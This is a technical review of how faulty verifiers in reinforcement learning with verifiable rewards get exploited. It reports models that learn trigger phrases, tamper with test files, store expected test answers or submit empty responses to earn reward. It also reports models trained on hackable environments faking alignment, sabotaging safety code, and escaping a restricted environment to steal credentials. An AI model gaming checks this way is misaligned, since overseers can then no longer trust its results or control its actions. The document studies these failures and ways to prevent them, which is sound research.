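For a broader test, the researchers trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word trigger that initially appeared in 5% to 15% of responses. The table gives four examples.

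| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |

The phrase "reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was rarer, and it disappeared during training. Correct answers earn the same reward as the trigger, so they can become common before a rare trigger does.

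A trigger must also work reliably. When "python" earned a false pass only 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the model stopped using the trigger. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but conditional advantage is calculated as if the verifier were perfect, so it doesn't depend on how often the faulty one accepts the trigger. A simpler explanation is that a correct answer always passes, so it earns more reward on average than a trigger that works half the time.

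### Tolerances on one side and false negatives

Halving the range of accepted wrong answers made training worse when the verifier then accepted errors on only one side of the correct answer. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and the policy's answers fall within 5 of some center. A tolerance of 10% in both directions accepts answers from 90 to 110, so answers centered on 100 always pass. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, about half of those answers fail, while answers centered on 105 always pass, so the update favors overestimates. The narrower range starts with a lower false-positive rate and therefore a higher J, so neither measure would have predicted the worse result.

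Systematic false negatives mostly slowed learning, because a policy can avoid them and still give correct answers. When the verifier rejected displayed formulas, the models stopped using them and then learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, which initially included nearly all correct responses. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic. A policy that learns to trigger false positives, however, can earn the full reward for wrong answers.

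Avoiding the rejection is impossible, however, if a verifier rejects every answer to a whole class of problems.

### Using a perfect verifier part of the time

If a perfect verifier needs too many resources to use at every step, a system could alternate it with one that needs fewer. Egashira and colleagues found that using the perfect verifier in one step out of ten mostly removed a plateau, though the model took longer to improve. With the "python" trigger, training still collapsed at that rate, only slightly more slowly. They had to use the perfect verifier in every second step to prevent the collapse.

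In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then accepted every response, so only the steps with the perfect verifier updated the policy.

Egashira and colleagues conclude that average error rates can't predict which outcome will occur. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a more detailed audit before training can predict it. The study trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain access-control decisions by citing the facts behind them. One faulty verifier checked whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision but didn't penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only three mattered. Its reward from that verifier reached 0.94, while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The audit had shown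 that this verifier scored padded explanations too highly. The audit predicted the kind of failure better than its severity, which varied between replications.

### Lists of labels in place of rules

Exploitable errors also occur in verifiers that nobody has deliberately damaged. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies logic puzzles in which a model sees descriptions of trains labeled eastbound or westbound and must find a rule for the labels. A valid rule might be that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. The usual checker tests only whether the rule labels each train in the puzzle correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

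The researchers detect such lists by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of names fails. The table shows how many answers passed the ordinary check but failed after the renaming. The test used 500 basic or easy puzzles, 250 medium and 250 hard. The last column gives the share of hard puzzles that each model solved with a real rule.

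| Model | Basic and easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

Lists were most common on hard puzzles, where responses rarely give a real rule. GRPO would encourage lists on these puzzles, since a list may be the only response in its group that passes. Helff and colleagues found no lists from any model that they classed as trained without RLVR, but their data don't show that RLVR always causes the behavior. Both original OLMo 3 models had RLVR training and produced no lists, and the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. The difference between OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1 is more informative, because the newer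 model had a similar setup but longer RLVR training.

Helff and colleagues found direct evidence of this by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary check and one with the renamed check. In the copy trained with the ordinary check, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The ordinary score then kept rising while the renamed score leveled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the copy trained with the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero. Language models used as verifiers can fail in a similar way. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the reward from one such verifier diverged from GPT-4o's judgments after about 450 iterations. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives general conditions under which the verifier's reward rises while correctness falls.

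### Cheating learned from another model's examples

A policy can't exploit an error that it never triggers, but it can learn to trigger one from another model's examples. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed this with the Countdown number puzzle. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test. It can edit both, so it can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the files to make the test pass. A separate check compared each answer with the original puzzle, but the reward didn't include the result.

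The researchers trained eight models with GRPO without any examples, and only two learned to tamper with the files. They then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before applying GRPO. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the 1.2% in which o4-mini had tampered with the files.

After this preparation, two of the six models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, tampered in 80% to 90% of responses at their peak, and their rate of real solutions fell. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever tampered, so a small share of bad examples is enough for some models but not for all. The share of bad examples matters as well as the number. Llama 3.2 3B tampered less than 20% of the time after training on the mixed data, which held about 190 bad examples, but reached about 80% after training on only 2,000 examples, 100 of them bad.

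The behavior also spread to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing programs that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. A language model judged which programs cheated, and its judgments showed moderate to substantial agreement with those of human reviewers. Qwen2.5-7B had cheated on the puzzles by altering the test, but on HumanEval models cheated by storing the expected answers to the visible tests.

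Removing the bad examples before fine-tuning kept tampering near zero throughout GRPO and led to the highest rate of real solutions, about 78%. This requires a reliable check of the examples, but only once. Penalizing detected tampering during training also reduced cheating on HumanEval, from 38% to 15%. Telling the model not to tamper was less useful. The stricter of two such instructions stopped the cheating, but the rate of real solutions fell to zero.

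*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzles and a set of examples, 10% of which showed cheating. Adding a learned reward for resembling the examples kept cheating rare and brought accuracy close to that of training on the true reward. The method depends on most of the examples being honest.

### From reward hacking to wider misbehavior

In 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe the design of that experiment and repeat it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

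Anthropic told a model about some ways to cheat, either by describing them in the prompt or by training it on artificial documents, such as news articles and blog posts, that described them. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where these methods worked. According to Khalifa and colleagues, when models that had learned to cheat were tested on tasks unrelated to the cheating, they pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code for safety research.

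Anthropic reported three effective remedies: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable. Inoculation prompting aims to stop the cheating from spreading into other kinds of misbehavior, but it doesn't stop the model from cheating during training.

The reproduction by Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, gave weaker results. They used two OLMo models and two of OpenAI's open models. All four learned to cheat when the prompt described the cheating methods, even though it also prohibited them. After training on the documents instead, only the OLMo models learned to cheat. In those OLMo runs, misbehavior averaged 6% to 13% across the evaluations, and much of it came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague.

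Cheating may not explain all of this. The documents alone increased misbehavior in two of the models before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not found. One OLMo model also misbehaved slightly more after it trained on the same tasks with the cheating methods disabled.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a clearer link between cheating and misbehavior. Misbehavior increased when cheating began and stayed flat in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Inoculation prompts kept misbehavior close to the level of those runs. Training on documents that described cheating as compatible with good behavior did not give the same protection, even though the model came to express that belief, including under adversarial questioning.

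Later work at Anthropic found severe but narrower misbehavior. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large model on 80 production environments known to be vulnerable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. The starting model never made such attacks. But the trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no reward for misbehaving. This looks more like pursuit of a high score than general hostility, and ordinary alignment tests would probably miss it.

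Qi and colleagues think it plausible that reward hacking contributed to recent real incidents. Anthropic says in its assessment of such incidents that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that the company is fixing or removing environments that encourage misbehavior.

Rewarding wrong programs that look like honest attempts may not lead to other misbehavior. Inoculation prompting leaves the cheating in place and changes only how the prompt describes it, yet it reduces the spread to other misbehavior. This suggests that a model generalizes partly from what the act means in context. Khalifa and colleagues describe a program that passes its visible tests despite mishandling overlapping time intervals. Rewarding it reinforces a bug, but the program contains no attempt to get around the tests, unlike one that stores the expected answers. Zhang found only honest mistakes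 in short Python tasks. If so, they would affect the model's accuracy more than its wider conduct. None of these studies tested the idea directly by rewarding one model for mistakes and another for cheating.

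## Training on wrong answer keys and random rewards

Rewards unrelated to correctness can still raise a model's test score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for math, with GRPO for 300 steps under several kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
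| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

The wrong answer keys were the model's most common answers before this training, on problems where those answers didn't match the official key. The coin flip ignored the response, so its J was 0. In Rad and colleagues' code experiment, a verifier with a J of 0 had left accuracy almost unchanged.

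Among other model families, most Llama and OLMo models showed little change or got worse when trained with coin-flip rewards or wrong answer keys. The OLMo models improved substantially only with informative rewards.

### Solutions written as code

Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior that training could have strengthened. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Training with coin-flip rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. If both accuracy rates had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by about ten percentage points, roughly half of the gain.

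Changing the prompt gave more direct evidence. When every response had to begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the untrained Qwen model's score rose to 64.4%, while that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding the word "python" also helped the Qwen model, but rewarding the same word caused a collapse in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. Their idea of conditional advantage fits both results, since code went with right answers for the Qwen model and with wrong answers in the arithmetic experiments.

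Code can't be the whole explanation. Wrong keys raised the MATH-500 score just as much when responses containing Python earned no reward.

### How clipping could amplify a habit

With coin-flip rewards, every response has an expected advantage of zero, so the average policy gradient is zero too. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping upsets this balance. Let R be a token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling time. With limits of 0.8 and 1.2, GRPO ignores a positive advantage once R is above 1.2 and a negative one once R is below 0.8. If positive advantages contribute μ to the average update and negative ones contribute −μ, the average push on a token is

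- 0 if R is between 0.8 and 1.2, because the two contributions cancel;
- −μ if R is above 1.2, because only negative advantages still count;
- +μ if R is below 0.8, because only positive advantages still count.

Clipping therefore pulls tokens back toward their earlier probabilities, but not evenly. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to pass 1.02 before clipping pushed it down, which is impossible, so clipping can only push it up. A token that starts at 0.02 is pushed down once it passes 0.024. Training can then strengthen the model's common habits without making rare ones more common.

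This shows the direction of the effect but not its size, since the likely token is pushed up only after it falls below 0.68. The effect also requires several updates from the same rollouts, because R is 1 at the first update. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, coin-flip rewards produced no reliable gain, although scores in single runs sometimes rose or fell considerably.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and reached the opposite conclusion. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Their runs without clipping often improved, while runs with it could get worse. They calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

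That ratio is weaker evidence than the runs, because it compares typical sizes, and the larger part averages out to zero under random rewards. Averaging about 300 independent responses reduces noise 17 times as large as a steady effect to the size of that effect, and each training step used 2,048 responses. The improvement in the runs without clipping is stronger evidence, because it shows that a model can gain from random rewards even when clipping is absent. Chen and colleagues found that clipping mainly made the model's output less varied, and that accuracy could rise whether variety grew or shrank.

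The effect of random rewards seems to depend on the algorithm. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards could raise or lower performance considerably with PPO and GRPO but left it flat with RLOO and REBEL. In a simple choice problem without a language model, GRPO favored options that were already likely, but the basic policy gradient didn't.

### Test problems in the pretraining data

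A model that has memorized test answers could also score higher by recalling them more often. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model could reproduce the rest of any problem in LiveMathBench, a set from May 2025. The Qwen model had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 problems in pretraining.

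Wu and colleagues then trained the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, and reversed rewards quickly ruined it. The comparison somewhat favored the correct rewards because they reflected how close an answer was, not just whether it passed. The model's other habits may also help less on long calculations than on competition problems.

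Shao and colleagues' results also suggest that familiarity with the test problems matters. On the 2024 AIME, coin-flip rewards raised the score by 10.2 points and rewards for correct answers raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, written after the models' training data ended, rewards not based on the correct answer changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Part of the MATH-500 gain may come from overcoming the effect of the prompt format, which would require neither memory nor reasoning. The untrained Qwen model scored much lower with its official chat format than without it, and Wu and colleagues found that training largely brought the score back to the level without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the latter is given a better prompt, such as one containing a few worked examples.

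### Gains in stronger models

Chen and colleagues think a model's strength matters more than contamination in whether random rewards help. They gave random rewards to a Llama model that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and it improved both with and without clipping. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much, even though it may have seen the test problems.

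This doesn't rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues note signs of it in both the Llama model's base model and its teacher. Shao and colleagues also found that the smaller Qwen model did improve with random rewards, but more slowly. A more informative test used harder training problems, taken from past AIME exams. Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed little meaningful improvement on them, while the Llama model and the stronger QwQ-32B made steady early gains. *Mirage or Method?* similarly finds that the starting model's pass@k on the task is a key factor in whether such effects appear.

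The mathematical explanation that Chen and colleagues offer is less convincing. If n of the G responses in a group are correct, they calculate that random rewards cost the correct responses an expected

n(G − n) / G

of reward above the group's mean. For a group of 16, the loss is 4 when eight responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But it is also 1.75 when only two are correct, and in every case it equals the entire signal that a perfect verifier would give. The formula may explain why strong models train more steadily than middling ones, but not why their scores rise.

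These explanations can all be partly right. Random updates may push a model toward what it already tends to do, whether or not clipping contributes. The score then rises if that behavior produces right answers, whether through skill or memory. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues present clipping as the explanation and state that such gains don't reflect real improvements in ability. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with uninformative rewards as a control, to show how much of a gain comes from the real reward.

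### Wrong keys that were right

The experiment with wrong keys had a separate flaw, because many of the supposedly wrong keys were correct. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined 20 of them and found that eight were correct. For some problems, the official key listed only one of several valid answers. In other cases, the checker treated two equivalent forms of an answer as different.

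They had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used Math-Verify and a GPT-5 judge to compare the supposedly wrong keys with these lists. This removed 16.4% of the keys and left 12,769 problems. A final manual check of 100 judgments found no errors. But the cleaned set may still contain some correct keys, because if only 16.4% of the original keys were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time.

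Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong keys. The model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than it did after training on clean data, 10.0 lower on the AIME and 8.5 lower on the AMC, a competition easier than the AIME. These scores were no better than those from rewarding any boxed answer, so the model apparently learned nothing useful from the wrong keys beyond the answer format. The trained model beat the untrained one with a single attempt per problem but did up to 6.1 points worse with more attempts. Smaller shares of wrong keys lowered scores less, by an average of 1.5 points when 10% were wrong.

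In Shao and colleagues' experiment, training on wrong keys gave a MATH-500 score only five points lower than training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang's removal of the correct keys probably explains part of the difference between the studies, but they also used a learning rate ten times higher. Their cleanup doesn't affect the coin-flip result, which involved no answer keys.

Changing the algorithm didn't make up for the wrong answer keys. With half of the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to ordinary GRPO, including DAPO, Dr. GRPO and the forward correction for known error rates. None gained more than two points over GRPO on all the benchmarks, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data.

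### Human errors in database queries

Wrong answer keys written by people can do similar damage. Zhu and Kang examined 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in ordinary language with SQL database queries, and found errors in 372 of them (62%). One author corrected each faulty example and another checked the correction.

They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on both versions and tested them on a separately corrected set. Models trained on the original data had accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected data. The forward correction didn't consistently help here either, and models trained with it were 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on the corrected data. Not every dataset has such a high error rate. Gupta and Joshi cite 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval.

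### Keys that match the model's mistakes

The harm from a wrong key depends on whether any response matches it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong key active if the policy can produce it and inactive if it can't. A language model gives almost any answer some probability, so in practice the harm depends on how often responses match the key.

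A problem might ask for the sum of the primes below 20, and a group of eight responses might include five with the correct answer, 77, two with 58 and one with 75. If the answer key says 613, every response fails and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem but doesn't get worse. If the key says 58, the two responses that left out 19 each get an advantage of +1.73, and the other six, including all five correct ones, each get −0.58. Training then makes the mistake more likely to appear in later groups.

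Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys were almost ideal for this because they came from the answers the model gave most often. The average training reward was 149% higher with these keys than with clean ones.

Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of key by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 math problems. The inactive keys were text that the model was unlikely to write, and the active keys were wrong answers from its current rollouts. The table gives average scores on six math benchmarks and on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. The untrained model averaged 24.8 on the math benchmarks and 27.7 on the other three.

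| Wrong keys | Math, inactive | Math, active | Other, inactive | Other, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Active keys did more harm than inactive keys at every rate. At 90%, active keys left the model worse than before training, while the model trained with inactive keys still improved a lot from the 80 remaining good problems. At 50%, the two differed by less than one point on math, and most of the extra harm from active keys appeared on the other benchmarks. Chance probably affected some of these figures, since math scores with inactive keys dropped 5.8 points as the number of good problems fell from 720 to 560, then only 2.5 more as it fell to 80. Choosing active keys from current rollouts also guarantees a match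 every time, which makes the test harsher than one with fixed wrong keys.

Gupta and Joshi treat wrong answer keys separately from exploitable errors because each key is tied to one problem. The policy can't earn rewards on other problems by repeating the same answer, so they expect accuracy to decline gradually instead of collapsing. Yang and colleagues' result at 90% suggests that this expectation can fail when few correct keys remain.

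Their remedy replaces a key with the model's most common answer if that answer has been the most common over time and its share has been rising. When half the keys were wrong, it raised the average math score from 35.5 to 41.9 for active keys and from 36.1 to 44.9 for inactive ones. It works because what the model learns from correctly keyed problems carries over to the others, so correct answers can become more common even where the key is wrong. The supporting theorem assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong key. In Shao and colleagues' data, the wrong key started out more likely, so the method would probably confirm many of the errors.

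### Why random keys caused a collapse

Zhu and Kang also replaced every key with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000. Scores fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below those of the untrained model, even though most such keys should be inactive and leave the model unchanged. The researchers stopped training early.

Probably a few keys matched by accident and no correct keys counteracted them. If each response matches its random key one time in 1,000, about 1.6% of groups of 16 will contain a match, or roughly one of the 64 groups in each batch. The matching response gets +3.87 for a number unrelated to the problem, and the other 15, including any correct ones, get −0.26. This one group determines the direction of the update because the rest of the batch contributes nothing. The Adam optimizer rescales its steps, so even these weak signals can cause sizable changes. Yang and colleagues' inactive keys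 rarely matched anything, and some correct keys always remained.

Rare rewards alone can't explain the collapse, because Shao and colleagues' model improved on random rewards with a pass probability of 0.1%. But any response could earn those rewards, whereas random keys favor responses that end in a whole number from 1 to 1,000, whatever the problem. Zhu and Kang's higher learning rate would also make bad updates more damaging, and because they made only one update per batch, clipping couldn't limit how much the policy changed. Repeating their run at the lower learning rate and counting how often the random keys matched the model's answers would help separate these causes.

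## Language models as verifiers

Even with a correct answer key, a verifier has to recognize when a response matches it. If the key to a geometry problem is π/4 and the response gives 45°, a rule-based checker accepts the answer only if somebody wrote a rule for converting angles. A language model can often recognize that the two are equal without such a rule. Trainers therefore use language models to replace rules or to review the answers that rules reject. This takes more computation and introduces a different kind of error. Rule-based checkers usually err by rejecting correct answers, but language models used as judges, according to Gupta and Joshi, mostly err by accepting wrong ones.

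### How much the rules miss

Huang, Zeng and colleagues measured the errors of three rule-based checkers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They took 1,000 problems from each of four math training sets, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to label which answers matched the key. On a sample of 1,000 answers, including some from general science, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

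The table gives each checker's recall on answers by a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepted, or 1 minus the false-negative rate.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mainly string comparison) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
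| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Precision, the share of accepted responses that were correct, was at least 98% throughout. The paper's introduction gives 86% as the average recall on math, but that figure covers only the simplest checker, and the other two averaged 92% and 93%. The science results are much worse because the answers are more varied.

Recall was also lower on responses from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to difficult problems that only strong models solve, since the answers to these problems are harder to match. If so, false negatives will become more common as policies improve.

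### Kinds of model verifier

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given the problem, the answer key, the response and instructions for comparing them. A fine-tuned generative verifier is trained further on labeled comparisons and writes an analysis before its verdict. A discriminative verifier gives a verdict or a score directly. *Cooper* (2025) uses a scoring model of this kind, VerifyRM, and keeps updating it while training the policy. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes mixed designs that write a critique and then output a number.

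In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to read a whole response and output only "correct" or "incorrect". They trained the models on about 43,000 examples containing responses from 15 models. GPT-4o labeled the examples, and people did part of the labeling. They also rewrote many answers in other forms to teach the models to recognize equivalent answers. Huang and colleagues class xVerify as discriminative because it writes no analysis.

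Writing out reasoning before a verdict doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to do this, its accuracy on their test set rose from 96.4% to 97.0%, and the cost of judging the set rose from $13.09 to $20.15. On datasets that xVerify had not trained on, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 95.9%.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader comparison. It contains 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response, and people checked the labels. A harder version contains 1,000 responses on which five strong language models disagreed. The table shows accuracy on both versions.

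| Verifier | Type | VerifyBench | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | Rules | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Prompted | 61.0% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Prompted | 81.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Prompted | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Prompted | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| xVerify-3B | Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 82.7% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | Fine-tuned | 92.6% | 87.9% |

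*CompassVerifier* (2025) presents its models as tools for both evaluation and training rewards. Math-Verify's low score on the main version comes largely from multiple-choice and text answers, which make up half the questions. It scored 85.6% on numerical answers.

Wrong responses make up 70.9% of the hard version, so a verifier that rejected everything would get that score, almost as high as GPT-4o's. The selection also limits the scores of the five models used to choose the responses. They split three to two on every response, so their average accuracy on those verdicts must lie between 40% and 60%. Yan and colleagues attribute the large share of wrong responses to large models' tendency to accept wrong answers.

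These judges rely heavily on the answer key, since comparing an answer with a key is much easier than working out whether the answer is right. Without the key, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the main version fell from 94.0% to 75.8%.

### Reviewing only the rejections

Rule-based verifiers seldom accept a wrong answer, so a hybrid verifier such as TinyV keeps the answers they accept and uses a language model to recheck only those they reject. This also prevents a weak language model from rejecting correct answers that the rules accept. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model accepted 76% of correct math answers on its own, while the rule-based Math-Verify accepted 93%. Together they accepted 96%.

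The DeepSeek model also introduced false positives. About a third of the answers it accepted after Math-Verify had rejected them were wrong. The pair's overall precision still averaged 98%, because most responses were correct and Math-Verify had already accepted them.

Huang and colleagues tested several hybrids as rewards, training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on two math sets and one science set. In the table, recall is the whole hybrid's average on the four math sets. The DeepScaleR and Skywork columns give average accuracy on six math benchmarks, and the science column gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions. Before training, the policy scored 41.0% on the math benchmarks and 36.4% on GPQA-Diamond.

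| Model that reviews rejections | Recall | DeepScaleR | Skywork | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Math-Verify alone) | 92.9% | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, prompted | 95.7% | 57.3% | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, fine-tuned | 96.8% | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| General-Verifier 1.5B, fine-tuned | 98.8% | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

The prompted model raised the math score by 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. More training with rules alone did not close the gap. However, each score comes from the best checkpoint of a single run, so a difference of one or two points could be chance. *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, which compared Math-Verify with 13 model verifiers, suggests that the choice of verifier matters less on DeepScaleR because many of its answers are plain numbers. The larger gain on science, 3.6 points with General-Verifier, is consistent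 with this, since Math-Verify failed to recognize more than half of the correct science answers.

### A better classifier that made training worse

The fine-tuned DeepSeek model is the exception in the table. Huang and colleagues trained it on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. This made it more accurate on answers that Math-Verify had rejected, raising its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But it did worse than the version without fine-tuning when used as part of the reward.

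To find out why, they had GPT-4o regrade responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. On DeepScaleR, the training reward and GPT-4o's reward stayed close until about step 450. Then the training reward jumped, while GPT-4o's fell steeply towards the end. The policy had learned to give responses with no meaningful content, and the judge used in training accepted them. The 55.6% in the table comes from the best checkpoint, so it doesn't reflect the collapse that followed. The two rewards diverged in the same way around step 400 on Skywork and around step 200 on the science set, where even the best checkpoint scored below the untrained policy.

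The judge's training examples probably explain part of this. They contained a stronger model's real attempts at math problems, so the judge would have had little practice rejecting responses that made no attempt.

A judge doesn't have to accept an empty response very often for the policy to gain from it. Suppose it accepts one 30% of the time and judges everything else correctly, and the policy so far gives this response only rarely. On a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, the rewards have a mean of about 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The average advantages of the empty response are then

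on this problem, (0.3 − 0.1) / 0.3 = +0.67

on a problem solved 60% of the time, (0.3 − 0.6) / 0.49 = −0.61

GRPO therefore encourages the empty response wherever it passes more often than the policy's usual attempts, which makes hard problems the most exposed.

Huang and colleagues also tested judges directly with 13 kinds of deliberately empty or misleading answers to 471 problems. One small math model accepted 77.9% of the answers of one kind. Larger models tended to accept fewer, but size did not guarantee a low rate. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% on average, while the math-specialized model of the same size accepted 12.0%. xVerify-3B accepted at most 1.1% of each of the six kinds reported in the main results.

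These attack rates didn't predict the training results well either. General-Verifier accepted up to 28.5% of one kind of answer and still improved training on all three sets. The prompted DeepSeek model was nearly as easy to fool as its fine-tuned version, yet the policy didn't exploit it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find the flaw, but the same starting policy did find one in the fine-tuned judge. The outcome may depend on whether the policy happens to produce one particular response that passes reliably, which an average over many responses can't show. Each setting was run only once, so chance may also have affected the results.

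When xVerify-3B reviewed the rejections, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the policy reached 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 20.4% with the prompted model. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend discriminative verifiers, which give a verdict without a written analysis. They argue that misleading responses have less opportunity to influence the verdict when the verifier doesn't write an analysis first. That is plausible, but xVerify also learned from more examples and more varied responses than the fine-tuned DeepSeek judge. A fair test would train the same model on the same examples, once with a written analysis and once without.

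### Empty responses and hardened judges

Some judges, including large models, accept responses that contain no answer, and policies trained against such judges have converged on those responses. Gupta and Joshi cite average false-positive rates on them of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. By the end of one training experiment, 94.26% of the policy's outputs contained no answer. In another, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly to empty outputs within about 170 steps.

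GPT-4o's own rate of accepting empty responses is a reason for caution about studies that use it to measure true reward. If it accepts some of the same empty responses as the judge under test, the study will underestimate the gap between the judge's reward and the true reward.

Developers can harden a judge by fine-tuning it on responses it wrongly accepted. In the most direct test Gupta and Joshi report, this cut the average number of false positives during GRPO from 655 to 42 over ten runs. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs account for much of the change in the average. Across two datasets, hardening prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge.

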